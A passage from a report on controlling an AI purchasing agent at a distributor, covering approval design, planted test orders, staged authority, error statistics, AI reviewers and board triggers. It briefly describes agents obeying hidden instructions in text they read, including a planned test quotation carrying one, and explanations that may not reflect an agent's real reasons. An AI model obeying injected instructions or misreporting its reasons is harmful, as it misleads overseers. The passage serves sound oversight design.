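The obvious remedy is to send fewer requests and explain them better, as the Chinese technology company Tencent has done with its coding assistant CodeBuddy. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this approach. Users refuse only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about. This evidence is only suggestive, because people also reject plans as a matter of taste, while few have preferences about routine commands such as listing files.

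A request to Marsh should fit on one screen and begin with the reason for the referral: "Referred because this supplier does not accept cancellations. Sixty shelving units, $7,000. Last year the company bought 20." The form could also ask her how many units to buy before showing the agent's figure. Answering takes longer than pressing a button, which is acceptable for one order a day but not for a hundred.

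Planted test cases show whether the approver is paying attention. The finance chief would mix fake bad orders in with the real ones, and the gateway would discard any that Marsh approved. Marsh should know about the tests but not which orders are fake. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often she catches bad orders. If she caught 18 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Two tests a week would provide about 100 in a year, and if she caught 90 of those, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%. The tests would take her 12 minutes a week. They would also make bad orders less rare, which would probably help her stay attentive. They cannot measure how well she catches the kinds of mistake that the finance chief hasn't thought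 of, so some should be copies of real errors from the company's past.

Collecting time and refusal statistics takes almost no extra work, since the gateway already records them. The FSB recommends investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and people whose frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with the agent. Neither statistic is very informative alone. Marsh might approve 60 orders in a row because all 60 were good. If she also took a median of 15 seconds over orders that need six minutes, she probably didn't read them. A minimum time would not fix this, because she could open the request and wait without reading it.

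The FSB also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. The distributor might base rewards on how Marsh handles the planted orders, but it should avoid rewarding refusals, which would teach Marsh to refuse good orders. It should also split the day's requests into two sessions of at most ten, because the testers did much worse as requests piled up.

If her results stay poor after all this, the company should stop counting her approval as a control. The finance chief would then set the limits as though the orders she approves went out unchecked.

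### Whether people can monitor agents in real time

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepts that monitoring of AI agents may sometimes need to be continuous or performed by AI, while institutions and individuals remain accountable. This position is more moderate than the claim, now made by many people who write about AI agents, that real-time human monitoring does not scale, though the FSB is often cited for it. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports the FSB's view that monitoring agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows. One difficulty is that a single task can involve hundreds of intermediate steps, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

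The claim is right about the steps. Even under the distributor's present limits, if the purchasing agent took 200 steps for each of its 20 daily orders, someone who spent ten seconds on each step would need more than 11 hours a day. But judging the 20 finished orders takes two hours, and judging only the one that the gateway refers takes six minutes. Whether approval scales depends on how many actions need it, though people who say that monitoring does not scale sometimes conclude that approval doesn't either.

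The FSB suggests keeping people involved where agents' mistakes would be most expensive, for example by requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, or by allowing agents to make payments only through a person. In its response to the consultation, JPMorganChase lists "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions" among its controls for agents. Tomašev and colleagues would apply stricter controls to actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database.

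Shankar S, another respondent, raises a more serious problem. In the FSB's examples, a person steps in when the AI reports low confidence, when software detects a frustrated customer, or when an accuracy measure falls too far. Each of these signals comes from the system under oversight or from another AI system, so if that system is confidently wrong, nobody is alerted. The distributor avoids most of this problem because its gateway relies on records that the agent cannot change, and the agent's reports of low confidence can add referrals but not remove them.

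GOLDAi, a company whose founder has applied for a patent on a related product, argues that using AI to monitor AI governs only behaviour and leaves open what authorises an action. It also says that someone who reflexively approves a model's choice, or lacks the time or context to judge it, is not an independent check. It would have models propose actions and a separately governed set of rules authorise them, with people responsible for writing the rules and handling the cases that the rules send to them. This design is close to what the distributor has built, but GOLDAi has a commercial interest in it and reports no comparison with other designs.

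When an order cannot be undone, the $40 it costs to ask a manager for approval is small compared with the possible loss. The case for dropping human approval altogether rests on results like Anthropic's, where a person added less than one percentage point to what the software caught, but those testers were clicking through a long series of interruptions. Nobody has yet shown that a manager who gets one explained request a day would do as badly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

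This is practical only if few actions are irreversible. Anthropic classified nearly a million actions by agents running on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 16 of 2,000 orders a day would need approval, which would take Marsh about an hour and a half. But Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where code is easier to take back than physical goods. If 5% of the distributor's orders were irreversible, Marsh would have 100 to approve each day, which would take ten hours. In that case, the finance chief should cap irreversible orders at 20 a day, and the agent should buy the rest from suppliers who accept cancellations.

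## Testing the system, keeping records and changing its authority

The finance chief set the purchasing agent's limits in the schedule without seeing it buy anything, and nobody at the distributor knows how often it makes mistakes. It is safer to start the agent well below those limits, raise its authority as the evidence supports it, and be ready to lower it again.

### Stages of authority

| Stage | What the agent may do | What ends the stage |
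|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose orders, which nobody sends | 300 proposals that someone has judged, covering quiet and busy periods |
| Low limits | Place orders of up to $1,000 for familiar items, and no more than $25,000 in any seven days | 300 orders with known outcomes and no serious error |
| Wider limits | Work up to the limits in its row | The expiry date, a significant change or a run of errors |
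| Reduction or withdrawal | Return to an earlier stage, or place no orders | Someone finds the cause, and the agent passes the earlier stage again |

In shadow running, a system makes decisions on live cases but they aren't carried out, so the company can compare them with people's decisions. The buyers would order stock as usual while the agent proposed its own orders, and the gateway would test the proposals without sending them. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, so someone should judge each disagreement without knowing which order came from the agent. If they disagreed in 40 of 300 cases, judging these at ten minutes each would take most of a working day.

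Shadow running is awkward when one decision affects the next. If the agent proposes 40 cases of paint on Monday and the buyer orders none, stock will still be low on Tuesday and the agent will propose the paint again. The distributor can give the agent a separate stock record that assumes its orders went through. But the distributor still won't learn how the agent deals with a supplier who responds, which is one reason to have a period of real orders under low limits.

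Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, introduced AI coding agents in phases. According to IMDA, it began in October 2025 with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Only GovTech's own staff could use them, only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data, and without connections to outside tools. During this phase GovTech built central logging and monitoring, created a process for connecting agents to approved tools, and tested these safeguards with simulated attacks. The second phase was just beginning in May 2026. GovTech planned to admit developers from other agencies and then contractors, and to add tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

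The distributor can treat users, tools and systems as separate dimensions of authority, as GovTech did. If the finance chief raised the agent's order cap and added ten suppliers in the same week, and errors then doubled, nobody would know which change had caused the increase. GovTech also used the first phase to build the controls for the second.

The case study is less helpful on when to move between phases. It reports no error rates, no measured standard for starting the second phase, and no conditions for returning to the first. GovTech found that people were approving too many requests, so it let agents run some commands without approval in an isolated part of the computer. That was probably sensible, but it gave the agents more authority, and a company should record such a change as an increase in authority.

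### What a clean record proves

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would therefore have been unlikely to produce a clean record, and 1% is the 95% upper bound on its error rate. There is a handy approximation:

upper bound = 3 ÷ number of cases without an error

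| Cases without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Errors a day at 20 orders | Errors a day at 2,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1 | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 1 |

A record of 300 orders without an error rules out an error rate much above 1%. At the agent's present pace, a 1% rate would mean about one error a week, which the distributor can easily tolerate. At 2,000 orders a day, it would mean 20 errors a day, affecting $40,000 of orders at the average order size. A record that justifies the agent's current limits may therefore provide very little evidence about whether to raise them.

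The company would need about 6,000 error-free orders to lower the bound to one error a day at full speed, which would take 300 working days at the present pace. The agent could place them in three days at full speed, but the company would be risking its money before it had the evidence. Replaying last year's 5,000 orders would supply most of the cases without risking money, although someone would have to judge the agent's answers.

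One error in 300 cases raises the bound only to about 1.6%, so a single error is no reason to abandon the agent. The company also should not restart the count after each error and report only the final clean run, because almost any agent will eventually produce a clean run.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative. When it goes wrong in practice, it is usually because they are not. The agent handles 300 orders in only 15 working days. If its mistakes come from bad daily stock uploads, which spoil every order that day, the distributor has observed only 15 independent cases. Fifteen clean days are consistent with a bad upload on as many as 18% of days. Fifteen days in January are also weak evidence about the gardening season.

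Representative cases include few rare ones, so the distributor also needs a set of deliberately difficult tests. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent follows procedures, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. It also recommends running each test several times, because the same input can produce different behaviour. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, one agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because it followed instructions in text it had read. The distributor's difficult tests could include a promotional email, a negative stock count and a quotation with a hidden instruction. It should report these results separately. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction in 3 of 20 runs, averaging those runs with thousands of routine paint orders would hide the problem.

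### Why success at one task says little about the next

People who are good at one part of a job are usually at least passable at closely related parts, and managers promote them on that basis. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that this inference is unsafe for AI agents. The title refers to a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which the AI model GPT-4 helped management consultants work faster and better on some tasks but made them less likely to answer correctly on a task beyond its abilities. The consultants could not easily tell beforehand which tasks GPT-4 could handle.

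Holmström gives the example of an agent that answers customers' billing questions. It may explain an invoice reliably but mishandle a customer who mentions hardship, even though both cases arrive on the same screen and use the same records. The mistake is hard to notice because the wrong answer is as fluent as the right one.

The purchasing agent's work also combines different kinds of task. Calculating how much paint to reorder is mostly arithmetic. But if the supplier has no ten-litre tins and offers five-litre tins at a different price, the agent has to judge whether customers will accept them. Calculating three hundred quantities correctly is no evidence that the agent can judge substitutions, so the distributor should count results separately for each task and give the agent no authority over substitutions until it has been tested on them.

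Holmström proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one workflow, on what evidence, and when it must stop. Moving the agent from drafting messages to sending them requires a new decision, however well the drafting has gone. The workflow's manager owns the record, technical staff supply the test results, risk and legal staff review the terms, and a senior business owner approves the level of autonomy. Holmström reports no trial of the contracts. The distributor's schedule already contains most of this information, and a small company that wrote a separate contract for every task would soon stop reading them. A line for each task in the agent's existing entry is probably enough.

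### Adjusting authority by formula

Moving between stages takes a meeting and a signature, but the agent's reliability may change much faster. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that adjusts authority at every decision. The policy is Bayesian, meaning it starts with an estimate of current conditions and revises it as evidence arrives.

The policy needs a proposal from the AI and another from an established method that the organisation trusts, called the reference. The distributor could use its old reorder rule as the reference. The policy then mixes the two:

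order placed = weight × agent's proposal + (1 − weight) × reference proposal

If the agent proposes 100 bags of compost, the rule gives 60 and the agent's weight is 25%, the company orders 70. The weight determines how much authority the agent has. At zero, the company would order the 60 bags given by the rule.

To choose the weight, the policy draws on both proposals, the AI's estimate of how likely each possible condition is, its past reliability, and a measure of the danger of acting on uncertain beliefs:

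Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × expected loss

Suppose trade is either normal or slumping, only a slump causes losses, and the distributor puts the chance of a slump at 10%. The agent reads new sales figures and judges them six times as likely in a slump as in normal trade. Bayes' rule raises the chance of a slump to 40%. The distributor is now less certain, its belief has moved sharply, and its expected loss is four times as large. Together these changes raise Belief-at-Risk about elevenfold.

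The policy picks the weight with the best expected result after deducting penalties for ordinary risk, Belief-at-Risk in proportion to the weight, departures from the reference, and intervention. It also accounts for how today's choice affects later ones. The AI's stated confidence can change the weight only by altering another input. This follows from the design and fits the distributor's rule that confidence never extends the agent's authority.

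Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment decisions, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The average yearly growth was:

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Like insurance, the policy protects against large losses but reduces gains. With the fragile AI, the portfolio's largest fall in value averaged 12.5% under the policy, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. With the perfect AI, the policy achieved only a third of the extra growth that was possible.

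A replay of real market data was less encouraging. With the most reliable AI, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was 0.39 under the policy and 1.56 for the AI alone. In another test, the policy raised the AI's weight from 26% to 76% as its evidence improved, which is what Dixon wanted, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. It scored best in three of four settings, but the score rewarded much the same things that the policy is built to maximise. On the Sharpe ratio, the policy's average rank only equalled that of a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

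The formula has more basic problems for the distributor, which can average two quantities but not two suppliers. It could also raise the agent's authority without anyone deciding to, whereas the schedule allows only the finance chief to relax a limit. It would be better to let software lower the agent's authority and have a person decide on any increase.

A crude rule may be enough, such as one where the gateway returns the agent to low limits after three confirmed errors in a week of 100 orders. If the agent's true error rate were an acceptable 0.5%, this rule would be triggered by chance about once in 70 weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would more likely than not be triggered within a week. A threshold of two errors would react faster but cause a false alarm about every 11 weeks.

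### Changes that reopen the grant

Test results describe the system that took the test. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes set off a review, including changes to the technology, the business, the agent's performance and the rules it must follow. For the purchasing agent, the list might be:

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may differ | All the tests, then shadow running |
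| New tool | The agent can take actions that nobody has tested | Gateway settings and difficult cases |
| New data source | It may be less reliable or contain instructions | The data owner's approval and difficult cases |
| New prompt or instructions | A few words may affect every order | A replay of stored cases |
| New branch or product range | The old cases did not represent it | Shadow running for the new part |
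| Unexplained rise in errors or refusals | Something has changed that nobody noticed | A return to low limits while someone investigates |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refining a prompt, but a small edit can have a large effect. If Helen Marsh added "avoid running out of popular items" to the agent's instructions, the agent might increase every order by a quarter. The distributor should measure the effect by running 300 stored cases before and after the change. It should first run them twice on the old version to see how many answers differ by chance.

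A vendor may also change the model without telling anyone. When an employee who holds a delegation leaves, the company almost always notices. It cancels the login, chooses a successor, and usually watches the new person's work for a while. After an unannounced update, the agent's good record still appears beside its name, although it reflects the previous model's work. The updated agent also starts at full speed in every branch at once, whereas a new buyer starts slowly and asks questions.

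The comparison is inexact because an update may change almost nothing or correct a fault, and Marsh holds the authority throughout. But she accepted responsibility for the agent based on test results that may no longer apply after an update.

US bank regulators expect banks to understand a vendor's model as far as possible and to keep monitoring it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The distributor's contract should require 30 days' notice of any new version and access to the old one during that time. Since vendors don't always give notice, the distributor could also run 60 fixed cases each morning before the agent starts work. If an update changed 5% of decisions, 60 cases would have about a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision.

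### What to record for each action

All of this depends on records that someone can use months later. For the $6,200 paint order that exceeded the supplier's weekly limit, a sufficient record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority relied on | Helen Marsh's row, version 3, in force on Tuesday at 10.20 a.m. |
| System | Purchasing agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
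| Data used | Stock count from eight days earlier; contract price; supplier record confirmed 34 days earlier; the grade of each |
| Proposed action | $6,200 of paint, five weeks' usual sales |
| Check results | Ten tests passed; supplier's seven-day total failed, at $52,700 against $50,000 |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, who opened the request at 10.41 and approved it at 10.48 |
| Outcome | Delivered on Thursday; invoice matched the order; paint sold within six weeks |

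The record should contain the actual values, because a link to the stock table will show the current count, not the one the agent used. For personal data, a reference to the original record is usually better, so that the company can still delete the data. The gateway should write the log, and neither the agent nor Marsh should be able to change it. IMDA likewise advises companies to ensure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures.

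The outcome is the detail companies most often leave out of the log, because it arrives weeks after the order and from another department. Without it, the distributor cannot calculate an error rate. The log should also include refused orders and decisions not to order. If the agent overlooks an empty shelf, there is no order for an auditor to find, so the log should list every item running low each morning and what the agent decided about it.

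### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

Adding a field for the agent's reasons would not reliably record what produced the order. On this point, IMDA refers readers to Anthropic's paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

The agent's logged reasons can still be a useful clue. In the tests by Google and the Singapore agencies, an agent filling in social assistance applications often included personal details the form did not need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to include all the information it had. The testers could then write more specific instructions.

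A company can test an agent's explanation by changing the reason it gave and rerunning the case. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a paint supplier for its faster delivery. Someone can rerun the stored case 20 times with both suppliers' delivery times set equal. If the agent still chooses the same supplier 18 times, delivery time was probably not the main reason. The test requires the original data, the instructions and the same version of the model, which is another reason to ask the vendor to keep old versions available. If the case can't be rerun, an investigator can still establish what the agent read, what it was allowed to do and which checks it passed. Those facts will settle most disputes about whether the company acted properly, even if the agent's reason remains unknown.

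### Audit samples and continuous monitoring

Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions every few months, and the Australian financial regulator has criticised firms for relying on such periodic assurance for AI. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely used internal control framework. It distinguishes ongoing evaluations, which are part of daily work, from separate evaluations, which happen from time to time. COSO's guidance on generative AI builds on that framework, and the distinction is useful for agents.

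The distributor places about 1,250 orders a quarter. If a fault spoils 1% of them, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including a bad order, and the auditor may find it three months late. Continuous monitoring covers every order and can raise an alarm within minutes, but it detects only patterns that someone thought to look for or that differ visibly from the past. It also produces false alarms. At 2,000 orders a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of good orders would create about 20 false alarms, or two hours of work a day at six minutes each.

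The two methods find different faults, so the distributor needs both. The auditor should examine all the largest orders and a random sample of the rest. For each sampled order, the auditor should start from the warehouse shelf or the supplier's invoice, in case the log is wrong. Internal audit should not run the daily monitor, because it would then be testing its own work at the end of the year.

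Banks have the longest experience of validating models, so their rules are an obvious place to look for a standard. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version, which covers testing, validation, monitoring, vendor products and the division of responsibilities. The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and simple rule-based software. If the distributor were a large bank, the guidance would cover its credit model but not its fixed reorder rule or its purchasing agent.

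Even for the credit model, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A company that advertises its agent as compliant with the guidance is therefore claiming very little. Agents are still subject to supervision, however. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a passage stating that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems the guidance does not cover.

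CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that, in June, people familiar with the examinations told Reuters that bank regulators were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, instead of writing new rules for AI. By October, examiners' questions included whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions and stop agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

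The agencies said in April that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In a separate request about IT examinations, one of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, asked how examiners could tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. One reasonable answer would be to look for staged limits with written conditions for moving between them.

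### AI agents as reviewers

Like Marsh, the second line, the specialists who monitor and challenge the people running the business, would need 25 people to review 2,000 orders a day at six minutes each. IMDA's suggested practices therefore include agents that monitor other agents, along with some human review. In one of its case studies, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra uses an AI model to criticise another system's answers to security questionnaires. If an answer fails three times, the system stops. A task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, but the case study does not report how many wrong answers get through.

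The case for AI reviewers is strong where people do badly, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Software does not tire by the fiftieth order, and it can compare each order with every earlier one for the same item.

The reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of errors unrelated to its own weaknesses, but only 20% of those that both models tend to make. If half of the agent's errors are shared, the reviewer catches 55% overall. A test with invented errors, such as misplaced zeros, might still show 90%. The distributor should therefore test the reviewer on mistakes the purchasing agent has made.

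Independence has several parts, and a different model provides only one of them:

| What the two systems might share | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The same model | Use a reviewer from another developer, and still expect some shared errors |
| The same data | Let the reviewer read warehouse and supplier records directly, not the agent's summary |
| The same misleading text | Keep suppliers' emails away from the reviewer |
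| The same manager | Give control of the reviewer's settings to the compliance manager, not Marsh |

Even with these precautions, the AI reviewer can do the second line's monitoring but not all of its challenging. Someone has to tell Marsh that her agent should lose its authority, hear her objections, and take the matter to the finance chief or the board if she refuses. That person needs a position in the company and a reason to use it. The compliance manager should therefore use the AI reviewer as a tool that can block or refer an order but never approve one that the gateway has stopped.

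The reviewer also needs its own shadow running, records and list of changes that require its authority to be reconsidered. The distributor should avoid updating the reviewer and the purchasing agent in the same week, because if they then began to disagree, nobody could tell which one had got worse.

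## Giving the risk committee triggers, reports and powers it can use

If Helen Marsh and the compliance manager disagree about the purchasing agent, the dispute may go to the board's risk committee, which meets once a quarter, or about every 63 working days. Between meetings, the agent would place about 1,260 orders at its present pace of 20 a day, or about 126,000 at its full speed of 2,000 a day. Its weekly limit would allow it to commit more than $3 million in that time.

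Monthly meetings would reduce the 126,000 decisions to about 42,000 per meeting, still far too many for a committee to look at. The committee therefore has to do most of its deciding beforehand, by setting triggers. A trigger is a threshold that sets off an agreed response when a measured value crosses it. For example, the committee can decide in March what the finance chief must do if something goes wrong in April.

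### Turning risk appetite into triggers

The distributor's board might have written this statement of risk appetite: "We accept small purchasing mistakes in return for speed, but no loss that would make us pay wages or suppliers late." This is sensible, but nobody could tell from it when to stop the agent. The finance chief can make it more precise by working out from the company's cash how much it could lose through purchasing mistakes and still pay everyone on time, say $50,000 a quarter.

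The trigger has to be well below $50,000, because losses keep growing until somebody acts and some losses are still hidden when the trigger goes off:

trigger = largest acceptable loss − loss before the agent stops − loss that nobody has discovered yet

The agent's exposure before stop is $100,000 over four hours, which would mean a $20,000 loss if unwanted stock lost 20% of its value. Mistakes might also go unnoticed for three weeks, in which time the agent places 300 orders. If 10% of those orders were wrong and each lost $400, the hidden loss would be $12,000. Subtracting both losses from $50,000 leaves $18,000, which the finance chief might round down to $15,000.

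The deadline for acting affects the result as much as the board's appetite does. If the finance chief had a week to respond, the agent could order $250,000 of stock and lose the whole $50,000. No trigger would then be low enough to keep the agent within the company's stated appetite.

Losses are also late evidence, so the committee needs some measures that change sooner:

| Measure | Trigger | Who acts, and how | Committee chair hears |
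|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed losses from purchasing mistakes | $15,000 in a quarter | Finance chief returns the agent to low limits | Within 24 hours |
| Orders outside the limits that reach a supplier | One | Helen Marsh stops the agent | Within 24 hours |
| Exposure before stop, all systems together | Above $300,000 | Finance chief cuts limits the same day | Within two working days |
| Time needed to halt the agent in a drill | Over four hours | Finance chief lowers the agent's limits | Within two working days |
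| Planted bad orders that Marsh catches | Fewer than 20 of the last 26 | Finance chief sets limits as if nobody checked her orders | Within a week |
| Systems without an accountable owner | One | Compliance manager stops the system | Next working day |
| Suspected entry into another organisation's computers | One | Compliance manager stops the system and tells the organisation within 72 hours | Same day |

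The signed version should give each person's name, telephone number and deputy. Nobody in the third column should need permission to act, since a finance chief who must first consult the chief executive may use up the four hours.

If each of the seven triggers had a 2% chance of going off by accident in any week, the chair would receive about two false alarms a quarter. With 40 triggers, the chair would receive about ten and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

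The committee also needs some powers it can use without a meeting. Its chair should be able to order a stop by telephone. After the $15,000 trigger, the finance chief should need the chair's agreement to restore the agent's full limits, because the finance chief set those limits and may be reluctant to admit they were too high. If the chair took two days to answer and the buyers placed every order by hand in the meantime, the delay would cost about $1,600. The committee should also have a small budget for outside advice, and the right to read the gateway's records and to speak to the compliance manager without other managers present.

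### A one-page report

The committee's quarterly report should fit on one page. Here is a specimen for the distributor, which by now also has a pricing agent and a refunds agent:

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed by the purchasing agent | 1,260 | 1,235 | None |
| Exposure before stop, all systems | $300,000 | $200,000 | Above $300,000 |
| Time to halt the agent in an unannounced drill | 1 hour 10 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | Over four hours |
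| Orders the gateway refused | 31 | 12 | Ten in an hour |
| Referred orders that Marsh overrode | 4 of 63 | 7 of 61 | None |
| Median time she took over each | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Planted bad orders she caught | 22 of 26 | 24 of 26 | Fewer than 20 |
| Confirmed losses from purchasing mistakes | $4,800 | $5,200 | $15,000 |
| Near misses | 3 | 1 | None |
| Systems without an accountable owner | 1 | 0 | One |

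| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Most serious near miss | The agent tried to buy $40,000 of shelving in five lots. The gateway stopped the second lot. |
| Trigger crossed | The owner of the contract-renewal software left on a Tuesday. The compliance manager stopped the software on Wednesday and told the chair the same day. |
| Decision needed | Sales wants a fourth agent, with its own exposure of $100,000. Should the company refuse it, lower the other limits or raise the total? |

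A good committee member would ask why refusals have more than doubled. The agent may be proposing worse orders, or somebody may have tightened a limit. A count of refusals for each of the gateway's tests would show which. Marsh is also overriding fewer orders and spending less time on each. Both changes would be harmless if the agent had improved, but she also caught slightly fewer of the planted orders, 22 instead of 24. That difference could easily be chance, so the committee should take no action yet and check again next quarter.

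A report of no near misses should not reassure anyone. It may mean that staff don't recognise them or don't like to report them.

The compliance manager should compile the page from the gateway's records, because Marsh and the software vendor both have reasons to present the agent favourably. At each meeting, the committee could choose one number and ask to see the cases behind it, which would take about ten minutes.

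### What Australia's financial regulator found

Boards often get much worse information than this. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees in late 2025. On 30 April 2026 it sent its conclusions to every institution it regulates. APRA (2026) found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge needed to challenge management about its risks. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at AI's unpredictable behaviour or its effect on critical operations.

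The rest of the letter covers most of the controls that a company needs for automated decisions:

| Subject | What APRA found | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Limited ability to challenge; reliance on vendors' accounts | Enough understanding to set direction and challenge management; a strategy that fits the company's risk appetite; monitoring with clearly defined triggers |
| Security and access | Identity and access controls not yet adjusted to AI agents; reliance on policies or checks after the event | Strong control of powerful accounts and of agents' workflows; testing of AI-generated code; a fallback where AI supports critical operations |
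| Governance | A tendency to treat AI as just another technology; weak monitoring after launch and weak procedures for changing or retiring systems | An inventory; an owner from design to retirement; people involved in high-risk decisions; staff training |
| Suppliers | Heavy dependence by some firms on one provider; few tested plans for leaving; few contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incidents | A map of the whole supply chain; contracts that allow scrutiny; realistic ways to replace a critical provider |
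| Assurance | Reliance on samples and on checks at one point in time; risk and audit staff without the necessary skills or tools | Assessment before launch and throughout use; continuous monitoring in proportion to importance; risk and audit staff who can test AI independently |

APRA's finding about access controls is the most urgent for a company that uses AI agents, because a board can't fix the problem by learning more about AI. If the company's systems cannot distinguish an agent from the employee whose login it uses, nobody can reliably count the agent's actions, and the committee's report will be wrong.

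The letter doesn't include the number of firms that had each weakness, so a board can't use it to see how its own firm compares with others. It also doesn't include suggested values for the triggers. APRA said that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but the existing standards already apply to AI, and APRA threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that manage the risks badly. The distributor is not a bank and can ignore the letter, but the middle column would make a useful list of questions for its next committee meeting.

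A board can easily reduce its dependence on vendors. When a vendor offers a demonstration, the committee could ask to see five orders that the system got wrong at the distributor. A vendor who cannot show any either lacks access to the results or hasn't checked them for errors.

### Which committee should do the work

Several bodies could oversee automated decisions, and each has an obvious weakness:

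| Body | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | It can set the risk appetite and ban certain uses outright | It has little time, and each director may leave the detail to others |
| Audit committee | It already deals with controls and meets the auditors | Its agenda is full of accounts, and it tends to look backwards |
| Risk committee | It can compare AI with the company's other risks | Many companies outside finance do not have one |
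| Technology committee | Its members are likelier to understand the systems | They may favour adoption, and may know little about purchasing or credit |
| Management committee | It can meet every week and knows the business | Its members run the systems that it is supposed to question |

In practice, boards often make the audit committee responsible for AI. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) examined filings by 80 of the 100 largest American companies by revenue. About 40% had given at least one board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier, and the audit committee was the most common choice. The share that mentioned AI when describing the board's oversight of risk rose from 16% to 48%.

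These figures measure disclosure in 2025, and some of the increase is probably companies writing down what they already did. Investors may soon have more disclosures to compare. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that the Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the SEC, has recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI.

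The distributor's full board should approve the risk appetite and the list of things that no system may do. The risk committee should set the triggers and receive the report, and the audit committee should check the report's numbers. A weekly managers' meeting should handle everything below the triggers. A company without a risk committee could give the risk committee's duties to its audit committee, provided another item comes off the agenda. Adding AI to the charter of a committee that already runs out of time at every meeting would achieve very little.

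### Whether risk committees reduce risk

Most research on this concerns banks, where risk committees are common and losses are easy to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the risk committee's members had banking experience, and how often the committee met. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans and a smaller risk of extreme losses, and their profits and share prices held up better.

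Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive.

Neither result proves that the structure caused the better outcome. A cautious bank may both lend carefully and pay its risk officer well. The Dodd–Frank Act provided a better test because it forced banks to create risk committees. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied and found no evidence that a new committee or chief risk officer reduced risk.

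In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) also found that creating a committee does not lower a bank's risk on average. They argue that a good committee should not be expected to do so, because its job is to keep risk at the level that suits the bank, and some banks take too little. This is plausible, though it makes the committee's success hard to measure. A company that sets numerical triggers can at least count how often losses exceeded what the board had accepted.

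None of this research covers AI agents, and a wholesaler is very different from a bank. Still, it suggests that the distributor should care more about the standing of the person who reports to the committee than about having a committee. The compliance manager should be senior enough to contradict Marsh and the finance chief, and the finance chief should not be the only person who decides the compliance manager's pay.

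### What the law expects of directors

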